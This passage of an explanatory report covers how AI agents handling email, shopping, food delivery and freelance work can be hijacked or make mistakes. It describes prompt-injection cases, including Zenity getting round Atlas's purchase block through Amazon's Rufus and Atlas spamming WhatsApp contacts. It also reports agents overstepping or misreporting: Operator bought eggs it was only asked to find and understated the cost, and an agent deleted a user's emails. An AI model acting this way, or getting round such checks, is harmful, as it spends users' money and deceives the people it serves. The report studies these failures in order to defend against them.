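How much Yue could recover depended on what the agent did with each email. Archived emails remain in the account. HackerNoon says that the agent "bulk-trashed" the messages, and mail services usually keep deleted mail in a bin for some time, which is 30 days in Gmail. If the agent had also emptied the bin, Yue would have needed a backup or help from the mail provider to recover the messages.

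### Reading, drafting, sending and deleting

An email agent's actions differ in how much harm they can do and whether the user can reverse them. Both also depend on whether an attacker is involved.

| Action | Harm from an attack | Harm from a mistake | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Stolen history, codes and login links | A wrong or incomplete summary | Not once the text has reached an outsider |
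| Drafting | False details in a reply that the user then sends | Wrong facts or the wrong recipient | Yes, until the draft goes out |
| Sending | Fraud against contacts, or a false resignation | Private remarks sent to the wrong people | Rarely, and only within seconds |
| Deleting | Lost records or hidden security warnings | Lost records | Usually, while the emails are in the bin |

A hijacked agent can do harm just by reading email, even though reading changes nothing in the mailbox. In the attacks by Zenity and Trail of Bits, the agent sent what it had read to the attackers' servers. The user can change a stolen password but can't undo the exposure of a medical letter. Reading a single email can also be enough to lose another account if the email contains a one-time code. When an agent merely makes a mistake, reading is mostly safe, because the user can ask for a better summary.

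Deletions can often be reversed if the user notices them in time. If an agent deletes 5,000 old emails and is wrong about 1 per cent of them, the bin will hold 50 wanted messages among 4,950 unwanted ones. The user may not miss any of the 50 until the service has permanently removed them. Archiving is much safer for this kind of work because it tidies the inbox without scheduling messages for permanent deletion.

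A sent email is hard to take back. Some services let the user cancel a message for a few seconds, but after that the recipient has a copy. If an agent sends a resignation letter, the user can explain that the agent wrote it, and a sympathetic employer will probably believe them. An explanation helps less if a contact has already paid a fraudulent invoice, or if the agent has sent a client a candid remark about them.

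A user who wants help with email can reduce these risks by letting the agent read and draft but not send or delete. This would have prevented the resignation letter and the loss of Yue's emails. It would not have stopped Zenity from copying the inbox, because that attack sent the data out through a program, not by email. Preventing that kind of theft requires limiting every way the agent can send data out, including the scripts it runs and the web addresses it opens.

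## Purchases the user did not authorise in an online shop

A shopping agent may have several ways to spend money. Amazon, for example, stores its customers' cards and addresses, and has let them order either by pressing a button or by asking its shopping assistant. In a study published in August 2026, researchers at Zenity hijacked OpenAI's Atlas browser. The browser would not press the button, but it asked Amazon's assistant to place the order, and the assistant did.

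### From a newsletter to a shopping cart

Zenity's researchers considered Atlas the best protected of the browser agents they had tested. According to Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, Atlas could not access files on the user's computer, refused to open certain pages and had instructions to ask before taking sensitive actions.

The attack began with a comment under a popular post on X. Anyone can reply to such a post, so an attacker can reach many people without knowing their email addresses. When a user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, the comment led the agent to a website the researchers had built. The site presented further actions as steps in the sign-up. Atlas opened Amazon, where the user was logged in, put a tablet in the cart and changed the delivery address to the researchers' own.

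Several classifiers could have stopped the agent before this point, but all of them failed. They checked whether a page looked malicious, whether it contained planted instructions and whether the user meant to act on a sensitive site. As with its other attacks, Zenity Labs gives no success rate. Atlas blocked earlier versions of the attack before the researchers arrived at the final one.

Signing up for a newsletter doesn't require visiting Amazon. If the harness had restricted the agent to X and the newsletter's site, the agent could still have reached the researchers' page, which posed as the sign-up page, but it couldn't have reached Amazon.

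### The order that Atlas could not place

Atlas stopped every time it reached Amazon's final purchase button. Researchers at Zenity Labs spent a couple of days trying to make it continue and failed. They describe the obstacle as a limit in Atlas's code. This is an inference, because they were testing OpenAI's product from outside, but it is reasonable because every safeguard that relied on a model's judgement had eventually failed.

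They then had Atlas open a chat with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and ask it to complete the purchase. Rufus placed the order, which was for a tablet, but told the customer that an Xbox would arrive on Monday.

According to NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts*, Rufus responded to what appeared to be a genuine request from the customer. The request was for something Rufus could ordinarily do and contained no hidden instruction. Rufus was therefore not hijacked like Atlas, whose goal had been changed by planted text. Its error was to misidentify who was making the request. Both were confused deputies, meaning that each used valid authority on behalf of someone who had none.

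OpenAI's limit applied to a click by Atlas, but the harm came from the order, which could also be placed through Rufus, a second agent that accepted requests from the same account. Rufus ran on Amazon's systems, outside OpenAI's harness, so no rule in that harness could stop Rufus from acting.

OpenAI could have restricted what Atlas told Rufus, but this is harder than blocking a button because there are countless ways to ask for a purchase. OpenAI would probably need another classifier to decide whether a chat message amounts to an order. It could instead write a coded rule that bars Atlas from using shopping assistants, but it would then have to recognise those assistants on every site and give up their legitimate uses.

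Zenity Labs concludes that developers need strict limits in code instead of classifiers and confirmation prompts. Its own experiment suggests that such limits only cover the ways of buying that their designers thought of. Amazon also offers Auto-Buy, which buys a product once its price falls to a target. An agent might be able to set up such a purchase without pressing the final purchase button. Zenity Labs does not describe testing this.

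Meta's Muse, an agent launched in September 2026, has a check that covers more routes. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026) reports that a separate monitoring agent must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. That rule should cover both messages to a shopping assistant and clicks on a purchase button. But if the monitor is itself a language model, planted text that misleads Muse might also mislead the monitor.

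### Messages to every WhatsApp contact

The researchers used the same kind of comment and newsletter request to reach WhatsApp Web. Atlas read the user's contact list and sent a message to everyone on it from the user's account. The Indian Express reports that Atlas messaged dozens of contacts and asked them to sign up for the newsletter too.

Atlas had marked WhatsApp as a sensitive site, and the marking stayed on the screen while the agent sent the messages, but it did not block them. Atlas's instructions also required the model to get the user's confirmation before sending a message, but this safeguard depended on the model requesting confirmation, and it failed too. On Amazon, by contrast, the agent never got past the final button on its own. Two sites are a small sample, but the comparison is fairly direct because the browser, the researchers and the method of attack were the same.

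The Indian Express calls the attack "worm-like", though Zenity Labs doesn't report that the messages hijacked any contact's agent. The messages could still do harm without hijacking an agent, since a person may follow a link from a friend themselves.

Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report on 17 February and wrote of "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments". It had already said in December 2025 that some attacks on AI browsers would probably persist, according to Nolan (2025) in *Fortune*.

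The two companies disagree on whether the problem was fixed. Zenity Labs wrote in August that there was no patch, because the agent's whole purpose is to read content and act on it. OpenAI maintained that its update from earlier in the year had addressed the issue. Both statements could be true if the update stopped the attack in the form Zenity reported but left the underlying weakness. Zenity Labs describes no test after the update, and OpenAI's statement gives no success rates. Nobody can now test this on Atlas, because OpenAI withdrew it four days after Zenity published the study.

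### What Amazon could have checked

OpenAI knew that the user had asked for a newsletter, but only Amazon could see and stop every order on the account. Amazon might not have known that an agent was typing. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) describes the same problem with Muse.

Amazon could still have noticed that someone had just added a delivery address and was ordering an expensive item to it. Customers do this for innocent reasons, such as sending a gift, so blocking every such order would annoy many people. An extra check would be more proportionate.

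A check that the customer approved the purchase would have to reach them somewhere the agent couldn't answer for them. Another question in the chat would be useless, because Atlas could reply. An emailed code is weak protection if the mailbox is open in the same browser, as Zenity's attacks on Gmail showed. Asking for the card number again fails if the browser autofills it. A request for approval in Amazon's phone app would be much better, provided it named the item and the delivery address.

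Amazon could also let its assistant fill the cart but require the customer to check out. Atlas would then have been stopped at the checkout button, which it couldn't press. Amazon says Rufus can add items to a cart for the customer to review before checking out, but in Zenity's test Rufus placed the order. *Shopping with Alexa+*, a help page for Amazon's voice assistant, lists "Place my order" and "Buy [item] now" among the requests it accepts. Ordering through an assistant is therefore an intended feature of at least some Amazon products, and customers using a voice device may not have a checkout button to press.

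Amazon's Auto-Buy charges the default card, ships to the default address and notifies the customer, who has 24 hours to cancel for free. Amazon could offer the same notice and cancellation period for orders that an assistant sends to a new address, and delay shipping until the period ends, so that a victim would have time to react. A phone notification would be safer than an email, which a hijacked agent with access to the inbox could delete.

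It's unclear whether Amazon has changed anything in response to Zenity's findings. Zenity Labs' disclosure timeline lists OpenAI but not Amazon. The Indian Express and Gulf News (*Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*) both report a reply from OpenAI but none from Amazon.

On 13 May 2026, after Zenity reported the attack, Amazon renamed Rufus "Alexa for Shopping". MediaPost's *Amazon Shifts Strategy, Replaces Rufus With Alexa Shopping Agent* reports that Rufus's technology still powers parts of the new assistant. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) says that its scheduled actions can fill a cart for the customer to review. Auto-Buy, however, still completes the purchase by itself. So does Buy for Me, which orders from other retailers using the customer's primary address and card, according to Chain Store Age. None of this rules out a repeat of the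 attack through the new assistant.

Amazon has done more to keep outside agents away. In September it blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse (Bishop, 2026). Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials, though Meta says the agent can't see passwords or payment details. The Paypers points out that Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep rivals out, since it has its own shopping agents and earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025. Whether the law allows the block is a separate question. Blocking works only against agents that Amazon can recognise, and nothing stopped Zenity's hijacked Atlas from filling the cart and changing the address.

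### A fake shop with no hidden instruction

In August 2025 an agent bought from a fraudulent shop that contained no planted instructions. Guardio, which sells protection against online scams, describes the test in *Scamlexity*. Researchers made an imitation Walmart store with a single prompt to an AI website builder, then opened it in Perplexity's Comet and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch.

Comet found the watch and added it to the cart. Without asking for confirmation, it autofilled the saved address and card details and completed the purchase. According to Guardio, the site contained plenty of clues that it wasn't Walmart, but the user had not asked Comet to check for them.

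The agent didn't do this every time. In some runs it refused because the site looked suspicious, and in others it left the checkout to the user. Guardio doesn't say how many runs ended each way, so the test does not give a failure rate. The test was also run on Comet in 2025, before Perplexity made the changes that followed Zenity's reports, so the current product may behave differently.

Guardio's test was somewhat unfair to the agent. The user had already reached the fake shop through an advertisement, a spam email or a search result, so the agent could reasonably assume that the user had chosen it. A person who believed the shop was genuine might have bought the watch too. Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns about known dangerous sites, was active in Comet but did not block the page. The researchers had only just created the shop, so it was unlikely to be on a list of known threats.

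Still, a person typing in a card number has a chance to check the address bar, which they lose when an agent fills in the form within seconds. Guardio found a similar problem with a fake bank email. Comet followed the link to a real phishing page and helped the user fill in the login form. The user never had to open the email, so they had no occasion to notice that the sender's address didn't belong to the bank.

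Criminals set up shops like Guardio's imitation. The security company Malwarebytes found 120 of them (*We found 120 fake Walmart stores trying to steal your credit card*, 2026). These shops target human shoppers, but an agent sent to one could also hand over the user's card details.

### Eggs the agent was only asked to find

An agent can also make an unwanted purchase in an honest shop when nobody is trying to mislead it. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes one such case. In early 2025, the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that worked in its own remote browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered".

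Fowler had given Operator his address and logged in to several grocery delivery services for the search. He didn't think about it at the time, but this also let Operator use the cards he had saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a minimum order of $20. Fowler said it could add more eggs to the basket to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart, and he left his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

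Operator bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. Delivery, service, priority and bag fees, plus a tip, added $18.24, for a total of $31.43. Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, perhaps because the checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

Parts of Fowler's request may have made the mistake more likely. He mentioned delivery, supplied an address and allowed the agent to fill a basket, all of which usually come before a purchase. But "find" does not mean "buy", and an agent that was unsure could have asked him before buying.

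OpenAI's rules required Operator to get the user's confirmation before any "significant" or irreversible action, including a purchase, and the company admitted that it had fallen short of its safeguards. It was also examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so this was probably not the only such failure. OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask.

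OpenAI made a similar promise for Operator's successor. According to AARP, the company said ChatGPT will ask for permission before "taking actions with real-world consequences, like making a purchase". But Thubron reports in *Amazon warns Perplexity with cease-and-desist over AI shopping agent* that when Atlas launched in October 2025, OpenAI's security chief warned that Atlas's agent might try to buy the wrong product or fail to check with the user.

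Operator appears to have bought Fowler's eggs through an ordinary checkout, so a coded block on the final button, like the one Zenity later encountered in Atlas, would have stopped the purchase. An agent that has misunderstood its task usually has less reason to look for a way around such a block than one following an attacker's instructions, but it might still do so if it wrongly believed that the user wanted the purchase completed.

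### Hijack, deception and overreach

The three purchases had different causes, although they would look much alike on a card statement because each is a charge from a shop that the agent used in the user's name. Atlas was hijacked, Comet was deceived, and Operator went beyond what the user had allowed although nobody had misled it.

Checking the shop's web address against its claimed name could have helped Comet, but not Atlas or Operator, which were on the real Amazon and the real Instacart. Asking the user to confirm the purchase would have been more likely to work in some cases than in others. Fowler would have refused because he didn't want to buy anything, and the Atlas user would very likely have refused because they had asked for a newsletter and the screen would have shown a tablet going to an unfamiliar address. The Comet user wanted an Apple Watch and thought they were at Walmart,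 so a request to confirm buying a watch from Walmart would have looked correct. In some of Guardio's runs, Comet left the checkout to this user, who then had to notice the fraud to avoid it. A confirmation that prominently displayed the web address would have given them a better chance of noticing.

One incident can combine several of these causes. A fake shop could also plant text telling the agent to buy five watches, and an agent that has misread a request may then be deceived by a fraudulent seller. Without the agent's log of its steps, the user may struggle to explain to the shop or the card company why they dispute an order placed from their own account.

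### What the user can recover

Only Fowler's purchase cost an ordinary user money. In the other two cases, researchers played both the criminal and the victim, so the losses below are what a real victim would face.

| Case | Immediate loss | Most useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas on Amazon | The price of a tablet, which goes to the attacker | Cancel before the shop sends it |
| Comet in the fake shop | The price of a watch that does not exist, plus exposed card details | Contact the card issuer and replace the card |
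| Operator on Instacart | $31.43, less the value of the eggs | Cancel before delivery |

If the Amazon victim notices the order before the tablet ships, they can cancel it and should pay nothing. Once it has shipped, they can't return it for a refund, because it goes to the attacker. The shop's records may also count against the victim, since they would show an order from a logged-in session and a delivery to an address saved in the account.

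The attacker in this case never needed to see the card number, so replacing the card is less urgent than securing the account. The victim should delete the added address, because a later order could go there by mistake. They should also end the agent's access to the account, or another hostile page could repeat the attack.

Cancelling the order at the fake shop is pointless because the criminals control the order page. They can also use the card details elsewhere, so the loss could exceed the price of the watch. Malwarebytes advises victims to contact the card issuer immediately, ask whether to replace the card, and watch for small "test" charges, which thieves use to check that a card works. The issuer may refund the money and can cancel the stolen card number, but the criminals will still have the victim's name and home address, which may make later scams more convincing.

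Fowler's loss was the smallest, and he received his eggs. However, groceries often arrive within hours, and faster delivery leaves even less time to cancel. Instacart had also supplied what the agent ordered, so a refund after delivery would depend largely on the company's goodwill. The WhatsApp victim lost no money directly, but a message can't be taken back once friends have read it and acted on it.

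A user can reduce these losses in advance by limiting the agent's access to money. Stav Cohen of Zenity recommends assuming that someone will hijack the agent and removing any access it doesn't need, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026). For shopping, this could mean staying logged out while the agent compares prices, or removing the saved card. A payment mandate, which limits what an agent may buy and for how much, would be more convenient.

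Card alerts are also useful because they don't depend on the agent's account of what it did. Operator understated the price of the eggs by $11.75, and Rufus named the wrong product. Fowler's card app notified him of the purchase within minutes, while he was away from the computer.

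## Food delivery and freelance platforms

An agent that orders dinner or hires a freelancer has to read text written by strangers. Food-delivery platforms contain restaurants' descriptions, customers' reviews and couriers' messages, while freelance platforms contain clients' job posts and freelancers' profiles and proposals. Both usually store a payment method, so an agent that acts on one of these texts may be able to spend money immediately.

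Korgul and colleagues planted text on copies of DoorDash and Upwork, and agents sometimes clicked on it. However, there appears to be no documented case of planted text causing a loss through a customer's agent on a live delivery or freelance platform. Most of the possible harms are therefore inferred from how the platforms work and from attacks on other sites.

### Which agents can order dinner

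Google's Gemini can operate delivery apps on some phones by tapping and scrolling as a person would. In March 2026 it supported DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats, according to PhoneArena's *A huge time-saving feature arrives on the Pixel 10 line*. In November Google extended the feature on its Pixel 10 phones from the United States to India, Japan and the UK. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) had it fill a grocery basket and repeat an old coffee order in two Indian delivery apps. Gemini needed some back-and-forth, then stopped at the checkout page for him to pay.

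Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) reports that another Gemini feature, the new Task mode, completes purchases through Google Pay and lets users set a hard spending cap beforehand. Google's example purchase was a phone charger rather than a meal.

Delivery companies are also building their own agents. DoorDash's agent takes orders by text message from iPhone users in the United States, who have to join a waiting list. It uses the customer's phone number to find their past orders and saved payment method.

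| Agent | How it orders | Where the user approves |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini screen automation | Operates the delivery app on the phone | At the app's checkout page |
| Gemini Task mode | Buys through Google Pay | Can set a spending cap in advance |
| DoorDash's text agent | Builds a cart from text messages | In the same message thread |

Digital Trends' *DoorDash will soon let you order food by text* explains that the customer confirms the cart in the text thread. A second agent that can send texts from the customer's phone might be able to confirm it for them, though nobody has reported this happening with DoorDash. Atlas got around its own purchase limit in a similar way, by asking Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order.

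Cross (2026), in *DoorDash AI Agent Orders Total Several Hundred*, reports that AI agents from other companies, such as Muse, Instinct and Fo, have placed only several hundred DoorDash orders in total. Cross also reports that DoorDash handled nearly a billion orders in the third quarter of 2026, while etailment's *DoorDash* (2026) cites an average of three million deliveries a day in 2025, or about 275 million a quarter. The two figures probably count different things or one of them is wrong. On either figure, outside agents account for far less than one order in 100,000.

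With so few orders, the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. If agents had placed 500 orders, each with an independent 0.6 per cent chance of going seriously wrong, there would still be about a one-in-20 chance that none did. The count may also miss orders that Gemini prepares in DoorDash's app, because the customer presses the final button and the order probably looks like any other.

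### Dinner for under 40 dollars

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to order a Thai dinner for two for under $40, including fees and tip. The agent finds two curries for $26, which come to $37 with $7 in fees and a $4 tip. Before ordering, it compares a few other restaurants, one of which has planted text in its description that poses as a required step for completing any order. If the agent follows that text, it could change the order in several ways.

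| Inferred change | Who gains | Does the $40 limit stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Another restaurant | That restaurant | Not if the meal costs about the same |
| Extra dishes | The restaurant | Only if the total goes over $40 |
| A larger tip | The courier | Only if the total goes over $40 |
| Another delivery address | Whoever receives the meal | No |

The agent could stay within the limit and still spend the money badly. For example, it could keep the total at $37 but replace the curries with $19 worth of smaller dishes and raise the tip from $4 to $11.

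An attacker would have little to gain from some of these changes. The person who writes a restaurant's description normally can't choose the courier, so the extra tip would go to a stranger. A thief who redirected the meal would gain only inexpensive food and would give the platform an address that investigators could visit. The tablet that Zenity's researchers had delivered to themselves would be worth much more to a thief.

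The most plausible attacker is a restaurant that diverts orders to itself. It gains from every order, its text may look like ordinary advertising, and the customer may never complain if the food arrives and tastes fine. If 1,000 agents read its description each day and the text diverted 2 per cent of them, the restaurant would get 20 extra orders a day, but at DoorDash's reported volume of agent orders it might get none.

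If the agent stops at the checkout page, as Gemini does, a user who named a restaurant should notice if the agent picked a different one. A user who asked only for "a good Thai place" has nothing to compare the agent's choice with. They can check the price, dishes and address, but the page won't show which restaurants the agent rejected or why.

### Home addresses and allergies

A delivery account holds the user's home address and often a record of what they ordered and when. A thief could use the order times to learn which evenings the user is usually at home. A hijacked agent could disclose this information by opening a web address that contained it, as Comet did with stolen files. Nobody has demonstrated this on a delivery platform, so the harm is inferred.

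The courier needs the delivery address, so an agent can rightly share it with them. The risk is that the agent discloses the address to someone who has no part in the delivery. An attacker could cause this, but the agent could also do it by mistake, for example by including the address in a public review.

An ignored allergy could do more harm than any other mistake in a food order. Suppose the user in the example adds that one of the diners is allergic to peanuts. The app may have no field for allergies, or the harness may drop the instruction when it shortens a long session, as probably happened to Summer Yue's instruction not to delete emails. The agent might also replace a sold-out dish without checking the ingredients of the new one.

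DoorDash warns that its assistant can make mistakes and advises customers to check the cart, according to Infobae's *Pedir comida sin usar apps y por mensaje de texto* (2026). Some early testers saw prices or photos in the messages that differed from those in the app, which DoorDash said an updated version would correct. A similar mismatch in a list of ingredients could put someone with an allergy in hospital, though no published report describes an agent causing an allergic reaction in this way.

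Even an attentive user might miss an allergy error at checkout, because the page lists dishes and prices, and a dish's name may not mention a sauce that contains peanuts. DoorDash's text agent remembers preferences such as leaving out coriander, and an agent could store an allergy in the same way. The software may then treat "no peanuts" as a matter of taste, like "no coriander". Someone with a serious allergy would be safer contacting the restaurant themselves.

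### Minutes to cancel

A restaurant may start cooking within minutes of receiving an order, so it can't offer anything like Amazon's 24 hours to cancel. Once cooking starts, the restaurant has spent money on food that it can't sell to anyone else, and either it or the platform has to bear the cost of a refund.

Delivery is also getting faster. In DoorDash's early drone tests with selected restaurants in northern California, the flight to the customer took less than five minutes on average, according to Infobae. That figure excludes cooking time, but a customer who sees a card alert ten minutes after the order may still find the food already on its way.

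Asking the user for approval before an agent places an order is safer than offering a way to cancel afterwards. A platform could also hold an agent's order for two minutes before sending it to the kitchen and notify the user's phone during the hold. This would help only users who look at their phones, and it would delay every such order by two minutes, though probably few users would mind.

A mistaken food order usually costs little, and the customer may still be able to eat the food. Cancelling quickly matters more if the agent has sent the food to the wrong address, or if it has left out an allergy warning, since a refund doesn't make up for an allergic reaction.

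### Agents on both sides of a job

Freelance work takes days or weeks, so users have more time to notice a problem, but they may also have more to lose. In August Upwork (2026) announced a connector that lets AI tools such as Claude and ChatGPT use its freelance marketplace directly. A client's agent can post a job, summarise proposals and prepare an offer. A freelancer's agent can look for work, draft proposals, bring up messages from clients and submit finished work.

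Like ChatGPT's mail plugin, the connector gives the model text written by strangers, even though it does not click through web pages. Upwork says it had also noticed AI agents trying to log in on behalf of their users.

A client who advertises a freelance job may receive dozens of proposals and ask an agent to pick the best five. Every applicant has a reason to influence that choice, and can try to do so by including instructions to the agent in their proposal. Those instructions could make the agent rank a weak applicant first or leave out a strong one.

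An agent that gives a client a false summary of freelancers' proposals could do harm without taking any action that needs approval. The client reads the shortlist, interviews the person at the top and signs the contract. Even if a rule reserves hiring for the client, the client would still be relying on the false summary. Reading a few of the rejected proposals would be a simple check, although it would use up some of the time the agent saved.

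A freelancer's agent would encounter planted text in a job post or a message. A fake client could use it to try to make the agent offer a very low price, reveal the freelancer's private details or attach a report written for someone else. Genuine clients also sometimes ask applicants to begin their applications with a particular word to prove that they have read the post. The agent has to follow that instruction but refuse to send another client's report.

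These attacks on clients and freelancers are inferences, since TRAP's runs on the Upwork copy went no further than a click.

### How an agent could release money from escrow

For fixed-price contracts, Upwork holds the client's money in escrow until the client accepts the work. This protects freelancers from clients who disappear and clients from freelancers who deliver nothing.

A hijacked agent in the client's logged-in browser could release the money early by clicking the approval button. Upwork could prevent this by asking for the password again, provided the browser didn't fill it in automatically.

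An agent could also cause a payment to be released by doing nothing. Upwork automatically releases the money for a submitted milestone, a completed stage of the job, if the client doesn't respond within 14 days. Upwork's *Direct Contracts with freelancers* explains that doing nothing counts as approval. If a freelancer submits poor work for a $2,000 milestone on 1 March, and the client relies on an agent to report which messages need an answer, planted text in the submission could persuade the agent that no reply is necessary. The freelancer could then receive the money on 15 March.

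An ordinary mistake by the agent would have the same effect. One of Upwork's suggested requests is to summarise client messages and flag those that need a follow-up, and an agent doing this will sometimes miss one. The deadline for hourly work is shorter, since clients can dispute only the previous week's hours. A client could avoid most of this risk by putting the review date in a calendar and opening the submitted work themselves.

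Escrow protects only money that goes through the platform. A dishonest freelancer could plant text that makes the client's agent suggest a bank transfer, perhaps to avoid fees. If the client paid that way, the platform would have no money to hold or return, and little evidence in a dispute. Fraudsters already try to persuade people to leave such platforms. It is unknown whether they have used an agent to do this, so this harm too is inferred.

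### Leaked files and lost reputations

A freelancer may work for several clients at once and give one agent access to all their files. The agent could attach the wrong client's document to a proposal, either because it follows instructions planted in text it reads or because the files have similar names. If this leaks an unreleased design, the freelancer could lose the contract and face a claim for damages.

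Clients can leak their own information too. Upwork says an agent can use "the full context of the work under way" when it posts a job. That should produce a better description, but the context may include an unannounced product or a customer's name, which a public post would reveal to every freelancer who read it. To prevent this, the client would have to notice these details in the draft, and after months on the project they might not think of them as secret.

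Clients choose freelancers partly by ratings and past work, so a freelancer's income depends partly on reputation. An agent could damage that reputation by promising an impossible deadline, sending the same proposal to 50 clients or submitting an unfinished draft. The freelancer can apologise, but a bad rating may still put off other clients who never hear the apology. There is no documented case of an agent making these mistakes, although people make all of them.

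Some platforms let agents hire people for in-person tasks. RentAHuman offers people who will inspect a shop or collect a package, and it holds the payment in escrow. A hijacked agent there could send a stranger to collect something that belongs to the user, and the stranger might not know that the instruction came from an attacker. This scenario is again an inference.

### What the platforms allow

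Upwork permits agents that use its connector but restricts software that operates its website. Upwork's *Use bots and other automation properly* defines bots to include browser extensions that act faster or more often than a person could. Upwork says that an extension may trigger a warning, a restriction or a block if it reads or changes Upwork's pages or automates actions. The company also says that it makes no exceptions for productivity tools, and that using one again after a suspension will lead to another suspension.

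Claude in Chrome often works more slowly than a person, so it might not meet the definition of a bot, but the warning about extensions still seems to apply. A freelancer who lets a browser agent check for new jobs could therefore lose access to their account and the income from it, even if the agent did everything they asked.

The connector is also safer because Upwork can control what it does. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, summarises the rules for the trial version that began in mid-2026. They put an agent's actions into three groups:

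- An agent could search jobs and view profiles without asking.
- It could draft proposals, messages and job posts, but the user had to confirm them.
- To sign a contract or move money, the user had to log in on Upwork's own site.

If Upwork enforces the rule on contracts and money in software, as the terms describe, the rule should stop a hijacked agent from releasing escrow through the connector. It would not correct a biased shortlist or stop the 14-day clock.

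Upwork released the connector to everyone in August. Its announcement does not repeat the three groups, but it quotes a customer who says that every action that changes anything needs his "explicit confirmation". A customer's praise in a press release is weaker evidence than the terms. The trial terms also made users responsible for everything their agents did and required a label on text that an agent wrote for other users to see.

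The label may help honest users more than it stops attackers. A client who knows that an agent wrote a proposal can ask the freelancer to confirm the price and the deadline. A fraudster who pastes in the text by hand could leave the label out.

Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, has stricter rules on automated work. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* says bots may not complete the tasks, because customers are paying for human judgement. A worker who uses a bot may lose their account and the money in it.

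DoorDash is more welcoming to other companies' agents. Its chief executive, Tony Xu, wants to build relationships with the agents' makers, according to etailment. DoorDash's own connector was still limited to early partners in October, and Cross reports that those partners used it mainly for office lunches.

### An experimental market for agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which AI agents acted for both buyers and sellers. The sellers were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in the other. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, with a language model acting for each. The agents exchanged messages and never saw a web page, so the experiment tested how they choose more than how they browse.

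Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The researchers scored each purchase with the formula

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is what a suitable purchase is worth to the customer, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They set *V* at twice the average price. If a meal cost $20 on average, then, a suitable one was worth $40. An agent that bought it for $18 scored 22, while one that paid $15 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating scored −15. A cheap mistake was worse than buying nothing.

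Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave them the three most suitable businesses. When agents had to search for themselves, they chose worse as the list of results grew. When the list grew from three results to 100, the customers' total score fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it can do.

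Bansal and colleagues then had some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents by inventing awards, claiming thousands of happy customers, spreading fear about rivals or planting instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the stronger planted instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Planted instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulative business.

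Even without manipulation, the agents tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third. Even Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted manipulation, took the first offer every time in some conditions.

The researchers say that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but this doesn't fit all of their results. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor about 4.5 times as often as the third (60 per cent of the time against 13.3 per cent). It is also unclear how much taking the first offer harmed customers in this test, since it did no harm if the offers were equally good. In a real market, where a better offer may come an hour later, it could be expensive.

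The finding is more relevant to freelance work than to food delivery, because freelancers send competing offers while restaurants mostly list fixed prices. A contractor could exploit it with an agent that replies within seconds, without planting any text. In July, Upwork began testing faster hiring through a pilot called Upwork Now, in which automated systems can invite freelancers to jobs, according to ConductAtlas.

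Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models. Newer models resist planted text much better in other tests, but those tests don't measure whether an agent waits for a second offer. A client could avoid the problem by having the harness collect proposals for a day and show them to the model together. This would probably work, because GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among identical businesses when given them in a single list.

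## Limits and confirmations built into the browser

A browser maker can't guarantee that a model will recognise planted text, but it can limit what a misled model can do. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), published the month before Google launched auto browse, describes Google's attempt in unusual detail. Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, uses the term "planner" for the model that reads pages and proposes actions. He considers it "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection, so the design puts several checks between the planner's decision and the click.

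### The checks in Chrome

Before Chrome carries out an action proposed by its planner model, a second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares the action with the user's request and approves or rejects it. The critic receives a description of the action but no page content, so text hidden in a review can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the planner has to try something else, and after repeated rejections it can return the task to the user.

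Because of this isolation, the critic can miss problems that would be obvious to anyone who sees the page. For example, a click on "Continue" may look reasonable in a short description but also accept a subscription. Parker doesn't list what the description contains. If it includes text the planner wrote, such as the body of an email, an attacker who hijacks the planner could also have some influence on the critic.

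Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use during a task, which restores part of the protection that the same-origin policy normally provides. In the full design, some sites are read-only for the agent, and it can also click and type on others. To shop for a recipe, for example, it would need to read the recipe site but act only on the grocer's. The agent cannot see content from any other site, including unrelated advertisements embedded in a page it is reading. When the planner proposes visiting a new site, a variant of the critic decides whether the task calls for it.

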